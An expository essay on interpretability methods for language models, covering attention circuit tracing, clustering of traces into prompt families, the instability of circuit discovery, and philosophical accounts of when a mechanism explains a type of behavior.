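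Attention depends on the differences between positions' scores, so a signal matters only if it adds more to some scores than to others. Suppose "Mary" has a score of 3, "John" has a score of 1, and other positions get negligible attention. Mary gets e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88 of the attention. If one signal adds 2 to Mary's score and nothing to John's, removing it leaves both scores at 1 and cuts Mary's share to 0.5. If another signal adds 1 to both scores, removing that one instead leaves scores of 2 and 0, and Mary's share stays at 0.88.

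An earlier version of the method did not fully account for this competition. Its traces of GPT-2 Small on the names task had 639 connections on average, compared with 154 for ACC++. Removing some of the signals that ACC++ found often affected the model's performance on the task, even though the residual stream hardly changed. This supports the traces, but their main guarantee is about attention rather than the model's answer.

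The method also has a large gap, because the trace does not show what caused an MLP layer to send a signal. Franco and colleagues traced Gemma-2 2B on the Dallas prompt and found a late head that moved information about Austin from "Dallas" to the end of the text. They reported no step for Texas. Gemma may not use one, but an MLP could also have computed the state without this appearing in the trace.

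### Families of prompts

To see how traces vary within one task, Franco and colleagues wrote the names task in 15 ways. For instance, some wordings began with "Then" and others with "While", and the people went to a place in some and had an argument in others. They used each wording with both orders of the two names, so that the right answer came either first or second in the opening clause. They made 100 examples of each combination and ran the resulting 3,000 prompts on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M.

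They compared only the traces that led to the right answer. This could leave out a lot, because GPT-2 Small answered only 79.7 percent of prompts correctly in a separate audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). If the model uses a different mechanism when it fails, these traces can't show it.

A common measure of how much two traces differ is the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (number of parts in both) / (number of parts in either).

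If one trace contains A, B and C and another contains B, C and D, they share two of the four distinct parts, so the distance is 0.5. Traces with the same parts have a distance of 0, and traces with no parts in common have a distance of 1.

A clustering procedure then joined the most similar traces into groups, and the groups into larger ones. One can call a group of prompts whose traces share most of their parts a prompt family. The three models gave different results:

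- In GPT-2 Small, the traces split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of the names.
- In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters, which mostly followed the wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, there was some tendency to split by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both orders and wordings.

The clusters depend on what counts as a part. Suppose that in two traces, heads A and B both send signals to head C. A uses direction 4 in the first trace and direction 2 in the second, while B uses direction 7 in both. The traces have the same heads and connections, so if a part is a head or a connection, the distance between them is 0. But if a part is a connection together with its direction, the traces share one part out of three, and the distance is 0.67.

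Franco and colleagues found the same pattern in the models. The clusters were least distinct when they compared only components, clearer when they compared connections, and clearest when they included the directions. For different prompts, the models use many of the same components but send different information between them. This agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that all the heads of the original circuit reappeared on their altered prompts.

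Even the clearest clusters are looser than the word "family" suggests. The first version of the paper gives the average distance between traces that share a name order or a wording, relative to the average for all traces. In GPT-2 Small, traces with the same name order had relative distances of 0.98 and 0.96, depending on the order. If the two groups are about equal in size, traces with different orders must have an average relative distance of about 1.03, which is only 6 percent more than the average within the groups. The same calculation for the other cases gives these approximate figures:

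| Extra distance between traces if prompts differ in | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name order | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Wording | 7% | 14% | 3% |

The results for Pythia and Gemma fit the clusters, but in GPT-2 Small the wording seems to matter about as much as the name order. The clustering can still separate the two orders cleanly, because a difference can be small and very consistent. However, two prompts with the same name order may have traces that differ nearly as much as two prompts with different orders. These figures are relative, so they don't show whether traces in a cluster share most of their parts. (Whether a family amounts to a type of mechanism is a further question.)

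### A typical trace instead of an average one

Franco and colleagues describe each cluster with a representative circuit, the trace with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster. For example, if traces X and Y are 0.2 apart, Y and Z 0.3, and X and Z 0.4, then Y is the representative, with an average distance of 0.25. Unlike an average circuit, a representative circuit actually ran in the model, so it can't combine parts that never work together. But it may include details specific to its own prompt, and in a loose cluster it can be quite unlike many of the other traces.

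The two representatives for GPT-2 Small suggest what changes with the order of the names. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair". Another head wrote a matching signal at the final "to", where a name-mover head then attended to "Kelly" and copied the name.

The other prompt began with Justin and Daniel, and the answer was "Justin". Justin is the first name in the pair, so a signal for the second item would not have helped. The same name-mover head instead received signals for more general patterns, such as words in parallel structures that repeat. The head did the same job in both prompts, but the signals reaching it at the final "to" pointed in partly opposite directions.

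A language model wrote these descriptions from the texts in which each signal was strongest. In a test on a large sample of signals, a second language model judged whether such descriptions fitted the strongest examples better than random ones. By this standard, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a meaningful description, compared with 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence that the head receives different signals is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

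In Pythia, the clusters may reflect smaller differences in mechanism. Franco and colleagues compared the representatives for two wordings, "working at" and "commuting to" a place. Most of the closely matching signals came from the same heads in both traces and differed only in the words they applied to, so two clusters can have largely the same mechanism.

The researchers also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The traces clustered first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same components across languages but often different signals, and the Spanish and Portuguese traces mixed more than the others. The distance between two languages' traces correlated strongly with how distantly related the languages are (r = 0.88), but there were only six pairs to compare.

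### What this means for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs might not form the same families. ACC++ explains the attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed, but it doesn't explain the MLP layers. If GPT-2 uses the name order mainly to decide where to attend, an ordinary attribution graph could show no difference between the two families.

Attribution graphs could also show differences that matter less. Because of feature splitting, the twelve "during" prompts would look less alike if the Jaccard distance compared single features rather than groups of features with the same function. Broader groups could make the prompts look more alike, since the traces in GPT-2 looked more alike when compared by components alone than by their signals. Comparing attribution graphs therefore requires a way to group features that doesn't depend on the prompts being compared.

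Probe prompting is an attempt to group features by their activity on related prompts instead of by hand. For the Dallas graph, a language model first lists relevant concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and capitals. One then writes a short probe for each concept, such as a sentence describing Dallas as a city in Texas, and records where in each probe a feature is most active. A feature that is consistently strongest on "Texas" goes into a Texas group. A feature that is strongest on "is", just before a city's name, goes into a group for saying that name.

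A test on five prompts in Gemma-2 2B kept only the features that fell into such groups. The reduced graphs had an average completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for the full graphs, so the selected features still account for much of the computation. But these scores depend on which features are kept, and would be nearly the same if the same features were sorted into different groups. Better evidence for the groups is that features within them had more similar activity patterns than features grouped by simpler methods.

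When the test replaced one city with another, about 64 percent of the features carried over. The overlap was roughly 80 to 92 percent in the early layers and 0 to 50 percent in the late layers. Some of the late-layer drop is expected, since features that promote "Austin" should not be active when the answer is "Sacramento". The test didn't include paraphrases or interventions on the groups, and English probes failed to produce usable groups for a French prompt. For now, probe prompting is mainly a faster way to label features, and it hasn't shown that prompts share a mechanism.

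### Telling real differences from unstable methods

When two prompts have different traces or circuits, the model may have done something different, or the method may have described the same computation differently. Méloux and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of variation. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated the exact effect of each connection for each prompt, without the usual time-saving approximations. The effects typically varied across prompts by about half their average size, so some of the variation is real. With a common approximation, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

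They then repeated the whole circuit search many times with the popular method EAP-IG, on three tasks and three models. When they drew a new sample from the same prompts each time, allowing repeats, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.56. The index is 1 minus the distance, so higher means more alike. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.80. It would be odd if rewording prompts changed a model's mechanism less than resampling them, so much of the variation under resampling probably comes from the method.

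Circuits are unstable partly because each part must be either included or excluded. If the threshold is 0.5, a connection with an average effect of 0.51 in one sample and 0.49 in the next will appear only in the first circuit. Circuits also depend on the method's settings. In a small Llama model, two versions of the same method found circuits with an overlap of only 0.09 for a task about comparing years. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8.

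ACC++ involves no random sampling, so it should give the same trace each time on the same prompt. But it uses a threshold, and a signal close to the cutoff may appear in the trace for one prompt and not for a very similar one. Such borderline cases may partly explain why traces within a family differ so much.

Even when circuits differ consistently, they may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and should continue with D. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, and extracted circuits for each band and for a mixture, three times each, in five Pythia models. The 75 circuits differed by band, with larger circuits for rare words, so the models seemed to copy rare and common words in different ways.

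Makou and colleagues then ran the circuits on words from the other bands. Connections found in only one band helped on the others too, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also gave no sign that the models treated the words differently. They call this phantom specialization. Circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band differed from one another too, while doing the same computation.

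Redundancy can produce this result. The search method tests connections one at a time and removes each one if the output hardly changes without it. Suppose two connections are each sufficient, like the two soldiers' shots. The search can remove either one, but then has to keep the other. A slight difference between samples may decide which one stays, so researchers can end up with two different circuits even though the model uses both connections on every prompt.

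To check that they could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The circuits for the two cues differed in both structure and function, as expected. The tests could miss very small effects and did not examine individual features or positions. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task.

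Researchers often test circuits by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so circuits that left out important connections could still seem to work.

Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits from one family work on prompts from another. There are still good reasons to expect a real difference between GPT-2's two name orders. A signal that marks the second name can't pick out the right answer when that answer is the first name, and Nainani and colleagues found effects of name order using a different method and different prompts. There is less reason to expect a difference in Pythia, where at least two of the families seem to use largely the same signals.

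A direct test would be to move signals between families. One could take the signal that the name-mover head receives at the final "to" in the prompt about Jack and Kelly, and insert it at the same place in the prompt about Justin and Daniel. If the signal means "second item", the head should attend more to "Daniel", and GPT-2 should become more likely to give the wrong answer. If nothing changed, the two families might be another case of phantom specialization.

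## When a mechanism counts as the mechanism for a behavior

Researchers who know which circuit a model used on each of many prompts could still disagree about whether any of these circuits is *the* mechanism for the behavior. The answer depends on how often a mechanism has to produce a phenomenon before it explains that phenomenon in general. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the early 2000s, mostly using nerve cells as their example.

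### Does a mechanism have to work regularly?

In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver defined mechanisms as producing regular changes, meaning that a mechanism works "always or for the most part in the same way" under the same conditions. Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* traces the dispute that this requirement started. Defenders of the requirement argued that a mechanism with no regularity at all would not help anyone predict or control anything.

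James Bogen objected in 2005 that some textbook mechanisms usually fail. In one such mechanism, an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell and opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium makes small sacs of neurotransmitter fuse with the cell's membrane and release their contents toward the next cell. Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, put the success rate at roughly ten percent, yet biologists accept this mechanism as the explanation of how nerve cells release neurotransmitter. Bogen called it "an article of faith" that the process would turn out to be perfectly regular if we knew all the conditions.

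Craver and Kaiser agree with Bogen that something is a mechanism because of how it works when it works. A rusty chainsaw that hardly ever starts still has a mechanism. They also point out that scientists sometimes want to explain only one event, such as how AIDS first came to South Korea. These are good reasons to think that an irregular mechanism can exist and can explain a particular outcome. But an account of a behavior has to explain a *kind* of outcome, and these reasons don't establish when an irregular mechanism does that.

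In *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, Andersen (2011) keeps the regularity requirement but loosens it. She argues that regularity lets us pick out a mechanism from the other causal processes around it. She also argues that an account of mechanisms should describe how scientists explain things, which matters more to her than giving a theory of causation. In *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* (2011), she adds that regularities are what mechanisms explain. A model's behavior is a regularity, so her requirement suits explanations of behaviors even if it is too strict for explanations of single outputs.

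Another of Andersen's arguments is weaker for language models. In her field guide, she notes that the usual strategies for discovering mechanisms don't work on one-off mechanisms, because nobody can experiment on them repeatedly. But researchers can run the same prompt as often as they like and intervene on a different feature each time, even if that arrangement of features never occurs on any other prompt.

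On Krickel's reading, Andersen thinks a mechanism that usually fails can still be regular enough if we can identify what interfered each time, or if it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases. Krickel thinks neither condition works. Biologists accept the explanation of neurotransmitter release without knowing what causes the failures, and the success rate isn't consistent either, since it differs between nerve endings and changes over time. A mechanism that never succeeded would have a consistent success rate of zero, so the consistency condition also needs a minimum rate, and any minimum seems arbitrary. If a mechanism produces an outcome in a steady 5 percent of cases, we would still want to know why it explains that outcome and not whatever happens in the other 95 percent.

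### Krickel's two tests

Krickel's solution is to compare a mechanism with its rivals instead of setting a minimum. She leaves open whether mechanisms themselves are types or particulars, but she assumes that a type of mechanism explains something because of what its instances do. A type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if it passes at least one of two tests, which one can call the forward test and the backward test:

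- **Forward:** the mechanism brings about this phenomenon more often than it brings about any other.
- **Backward:** no other mechanism brings about this phenomenon as often as this one does.

(Her own terms are "comparative regularity" and "comparative reverse regularity".)

The idea behind the backward test comes from an old example in the philosophy of explanation. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop the disorder called paresis, but everyone who has paresis has had syphilis. So syphilis explains paresis even though it seldom causes it. Krickel applies the same reasoning to cancer. Damage to a cell's DNA can lead to abnormal growth and then to cancer, but it more often leads only to hidden ("occult") cancer. The mechanism therefore fails the forward test, but it passes the backward test because no rival mechanism produces cancer as often.

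The backward test identifies the mechanism that produces a phenomenon most often. Requiring one mechanism to produce *every* instance would be too strict. Dizziness, for example, can result from a sudden fall in blood pressure, a disorder of the inner ear or a medication.

It is not clear that the mechanism for neurotransmitter release passes the forward test, though Krickel thinks it passes both tests. She assumes that the failures have no single type of effect in common. But if "nothing is released" counts as a type of outcome, the mechanism produces that outcome about nine times as often as a release. The mechanism still passes the backward test, so her verdict holds, but the example suggests that the results depend on how we sort outcomes into types.

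### A behavior with three circuits

Suppose a model sometimes completes a sentence by repeating a person's name from earlier in the text. It does this on 1,000 prompts in a large set, using circuit 1 on 450 of them, circuit 2 on 300 and circuit 3 on 250.

Circuit 1 runs on 2,000 prompts. It makes the model repeat a person's name on 450 of them and a common noun on 900. On the other 650, the model repeats various other things, none of them on more than 100 prompts.

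Circuit 1 fails the forward test because it leads to common nouns twice as often as to names. It passes the backward test because it produces more of the names than either of the other circuits. By Krickel's standard, it therefore explains the behavior, even though it produces fewer than half of the names.

Sorting the same facts into types differently can change both results:

| How one sorts the types | Forward test for circuit 1 | Backward test for circuit 1 |
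|---|---|---|
| As described above | Fails (450 against 900) | Passes (450 against 300) |
| Circuits 2 and 3 count as one type | Fails (450 against 900) | Fails (450 against 550) |
| Common nouns count as three types of output, with 300 prompts each | Passes (450 against 300) | Passes (450 against 300) |

One could also describe the phenomenon more broadly, as repeating *anything* from earlier in the text. Circuit 1 does that on all 2,000 prompts, so it easily passes the forward test. Its failure in the original example therefore doesn't count against it as an explanation. A circuit with many uses may fail the forward test for each of them. Krickel allows one mechanism to explain more than one phenomenon, as long as the phenomena occur in different contexts. Her example is a mechanism that copies a cell's DNA in normal surroundings and copies it again, harmfully, in abnormal ones.

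The results also depend on which prompts researchers include in a study, whereas how often a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter is mostly set by nature. If researchers added another 300 prompts of the kind that circuit 2 handles, circuit 2 would account for 600 cases and circuit 1 would fail the backward test. So a claim that a circuit is the most common source of a behavior should specify the population of prompts it covers.

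Using the tests to find *the* mechanism raises another problem. Suppose circuit 3 runs only on its 250 prompts and always leads to a name. It then passes the forward test, so circuits 1 and 3 both explain the behavior. If circuit 2 has some other, more frequent use, it passes neither test, although it accounts for more of the names than circuit 3 does. Krickel's tests seem better suited to deciding when a mechanism is *an* explanation of a behavior, because calling something *the* mechanism suggests that it covers most of the cases, which neither test requires.

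The example also assumes that the model uses only one circuit on each prompt. On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. Someone counting prompts by route could assign this one to both routes or only to the one that contributed more, and Krickel's tests give no rule for choosing.

### When two mechanisms are of the same type

Counting circuits requires first deciding which ones are the same. The simplest proposal is that two mechanisms are of the same type if they bring about the same phenomenon. Krickel rejects this because, by definition, one phenomenon could then never have two types of mechanism.

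The alternative is to compare what is inside the mechanisms. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) discusses this approach in the study of the brain. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's small head movements. He answered correctly without calculating, so it makes sense to say that he and a human mathematician have different capacities. Researchers often split a capacity in two when they find that two kinds of mechanism produce it.

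The rule works only if one already knows when two mechanisms are of different kinds. No two instances of a biological mechanism match atom for atom, so treating them as the same always means ignoring some differences. Francken and colleagues call this the abstraction problem. For example, the brain uses expectations to make sense of unclear images. One hypothesis is that it suppresses signals that match the expectation, so only the errors travel onward. Another is that it sharpens those signals. Both mechanisms use prediction to improve perception, and they look different only in a more detailed description.

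Many philosophers conclude that there is no single correct way to sort mechanisms into types. Glennan and Illari (2018) take this pluralist view in *Varieties of Mechanisms*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think mechanisms can be classified by their phenomena, parts, activities, organization or origin, and that these classifications can be equally objective. Circuits 2 and 3 in the example might have different features arranged in the same way. They would then belong to the same type when classified by organization but to different types when classified by parts, so whether circuit 1 passes the backward test would depend on which classification is used.

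Francken and colleagues are pluralists too. They hold that two mechanisms are of the same kind when they have no *relevant* differences, and that relevance depends on the phenomenon to be explained. This leads to a circle, because researchers often look at mechanisms to find out whether they are dealing with one phenomenon or two. For example, in one psychological test, people must stop themselves from pressing a key when they see a signal. In another, they must press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists think both tests measure the ability to hold back a response. They can check this by seeing whether the two tests engage the same brain mechanism, but to decide whether the mechanisms are the same, they need to know which ability they are studying.

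The same circle arises when someone asks whether a model adds in the same way when it answers "calc: 36+59=" and when it continues a column of figures. Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious, because researchers can start with a rough idea of the ability, use it to compare mechanisms, and then revise the idea or the tests. They expect gradual progress, with each round correcting the one before.

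It can also be unclear where a mechanism ends. Francken and colleagues ask whether the power source of an electromagnet is part of the magnet or only a condition for it to work. Similarly, GPT-2's mechanisms for the two orders of names may differ only if attention patterns count as part of the mechanism and not as background.

Pluralism can make generality seem too easy to establish. If investigators may choose how coarsely to describe a mechanism, they can count any two traces as instances of one type. "Some features became active and raised the score of the right answer" is true of nearly every correct output a model gives. Pluralists answer that once someone has chosen a description, the facts determine which mechanisms fit it. That is true, but a description this vague fits almost every mechanism.

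Franklin-Hall (2016) notes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that a single model must be somewhat abstract to apply to all the systems behind a regularity, so abstraction alone isn't a fault. Checking whether a description predicts the effect of an intervention is more useful than checking how abstract it is. Suppose a researcher describes a type of mechanism as looking up the last digits of two numbers. If a prompt belongs to that type, replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 should change the last digit of the answer from 5 to 8. Claude's prediction of the year in the journal citation did change in this way. Grouping two traces under the vague description would support no such prediction.

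It also helps to choose the types before counting. Otherwise researchers could merge or split the rival circuits until the one they favor passes.

### Schemas, sketches and examples

A mechanism schema, such as "DNA → RNA → protein" in biology, leaves out whatever varies between instances of a type. The schema for the Dallas prompt might be "city → state → capital". Dallas, Texas and Austin are one instance, and Oakland, California and Sacramento are another. For Seattle, Washington and Olympia, the schema predicts that features for Washington will be active between the question and the answer, and that replacing them with features for another state will change the answer.

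Andersen points out that several distinct mechanisms can fit one schema, with different parts playing broadly similar roles. This is useful for traces because a transcoder may have one feature for California and several narrow ones for Texas. Either a single feature or a group can then fill the schema's slot for the state.

A schema leaves out details that researchers could supply, while a mechanism sketch has gaps they can't yet fill, often covered by a word such as "activates" or "inhibits". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the difference as a matter of degree. An attribution graph is a sketch wherever error terms carry much of the influence. A general account based on many graphs with such gaps might look like a schema, but some of the details it leaves out would be ones that nobody knows.

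One can also explain a type of mechanism without a general description. Craver and Kaiser, building on work by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, observe that diagrams in biology textbooks usually show a single representative mechanism. Biologists typically describe how something works in one strain of one species, such as ordinary fruit flies, and then note how other strains and species vary. On this view, a model can be general without containing any general statements, because its generality is the range of cases to which people can apply it.

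By this standard, a single trace, with all its particular features, could explain a behavior. The representative circuits that Franco and colleagues chose for their clusters work this way. But a trace does not show how far it applies, just as a drawing of a fruit fly's chromosomes does not show which other animals have similar ones. Researchers have to establish that separately.

### Which parts of two traces have to match

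The philosopher Daniel Steel has studied this problem in biology and medicine, where researchers often test something on animals to learn about people. To justify the inference, they need to know that the animals and people are alike in the relevant ways. But if they already knew that much about people, they would not need the animals. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

Researchers can easily escape the circle for any particular prompt by tracing that prompt. But they can't trace every prompt that people might write, so they still need a reason to think their existing traces will apply to the others.

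Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which Craver and Kaiser describe as follows. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model organism. They then compare it with the target's mechanism only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. The fewer important differences they find there, the stronger the case for extrapolating. They can often concentrate on late stages, since an important early difference should show up later. If everything has to pass through one bottleneck stage, similarity at that stage may allow them to ignore differences before it.

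Suppose someone wants to know whether the trace of the Dallas prompt can stand for the same question about Seattle. One could choose the stages like this:

| Stage | Compare it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the city | No | The schema allows these to differ |
| Features for the state | Yes | The model might answer without them |
| Direct route from the city to the answer | Yes | It might do more of the work for one city than for the other |
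| Attention that brings information to the end of the prompt | Yes | Different heads might carry different information |
| Error terms at these stages | Yes | They could hide a different mechanism |
| Features for saying the name of the capital | Not much | They would probably be active whichever route the model used |

The last row is an exception to Steel's advice about late stages. That advice works when an early difference leaves some sign later. If the model can reach the same answer by two routes, the end of the trace may look the same for both.

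Bottlenecks are also rare in a transformer, because information can skip layers. The best candidate is the movement of information between positions, since whatever the model computes at "Seattle" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to a later position. Comparing what the attention heads carry would therefore be valuable, but ordinary attribution graphs do not explain why the heads attended where they did.

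Finding the same kind of feature in both traces also doesn't show that both answers depend on it. In the Dallas prompt, replacing the Texas features changed the answer. If replacing the Washington features in the Seattle prompt didn't change "Olympia", the shortcut would presumably be strong enough to produce the answer by itself. The Dallas trace could then still be a fair guide to what contributes to the Seattle answer, but not to what that answer depends on.

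How similar the mechanisms must be depends on the question. Craver and Kaiser note that if researchers only want to know whether a drug makes a side effect more or less likely, small differences between the mechanisms may not matter. Likewise, someone who asks only whether features for a state help to promote its capital can ignore differences in the strength of the effect, but someone who wants to predict when the model will get a capital wrong has to account for them.

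Steel's method of looking for differences where they are most likely also applies to choosing prompts. The best prompts to trace next are those on which the mechanism might well change. For the question about capitals, these could include a little-known town, a city that is itself the capital and a city that shares its name with places in other states. Finding the same mechanism on a few of these would be better evidence than ten more traces of large, famous cities. Nainani and colleagues chose their prompts this way when they repeated the right name, and the algorithm attributed to the circuit did not apply to the new prompts.

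Biologists sometimes have another reason to extrapolate: they expect the mechanisms of heredity to be similar in different species because those mechanisms are very old and related species inherited them. Craver and Kaiser point out that the history of life happened only once, so here a one-off process supports a general conclusion. Training a language model could play a similar role. One training process produced the weights used for every prompt, so it is reasonable to expect the model to reuse what it learned. This reason is weaker than a comparison, though, because the same training also gave Haiku the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

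### One behavior or several?

If careful comparison shows that the three circuits for repeating a name are different, one could say that the behavior has no single mechanism, that it has a disjunctive mechanism ("circuit 1 or circuit 2 or circuit 3"), or that it is several behaviors rather than one.

The first verdict is natural for dizziness, because a doctor can explain why a particular patient is dizzy, but nobody expects all dizziness to share a mechanism. For a language model, this verdict fits best if the circuits have little in common except their output and nothing about a prompt indicates which one the model will use. We could then explain each answer without having an explanation of the behavior as a whole.

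A disjunctive mechanism covers all 1,000 prompts, but so would 1,000 separate traces joined with "or", and we would learn nothing from that list about the next prompt. To be informative, the description has to include when each circuit runs. Krickel suggests something similar for phenomena with more than one mechanism. In her view, the different mechanisms typically occur in different contexts. Insects and people both see, for instance, but with different kinds of eye. If circuit 2 ran exactly when the right name came first in the text, it would be the only source of the behavior in that context and would easily pass the backward test there.

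Treating the behavior as several behaviors follows the rule that Francken and colleagues illustrate with Clever Hans. The strongest reason for this is that the circuits would produce different results on new prompts. Hans could not have answered without seeing someone who knew the answer, while a person who can add could have. If circuit 2 failed whenever a text contained three names but circuit 1 still worked, "the model can repeat the right name" would poorly predict what the model will do.

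Splitting can also go too far. If researchers split a behavior every time they find a second circuit, it becomes true by definition that every behavior has exactly one mechanism. Francken and colleagues allow researchers to recognize the two finer capacities in addition to the broader one, which seems sensible because people who use a model may care whether it repeats the right name, whatever circuit it uses.

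Researchers can describe several circuits as one behavior with a disjunctive mechanism, stating the context for each circuit, or as several behaviors. The choice is largely a matter of wording, since both descriptions lead to the same predictions. Whether such contexts exist is a factual question, which researchers can answer by predicting the circuit from the prompt before they run the trace. Circuits that work together on the same prompt, such as the paths for the rough size and the last digit of a sum, fit none of the three verdicts and are better described as parts of one mechanism.

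In the names task, GPT-2's traces divided cleanly by the order of the names, so the contexts are easy to state. If moving a signal from a prompt with one order to a prompt with the other made the model answer incorrectly, it would be reasonable to say that GPT-2 has one mechanism for each order.
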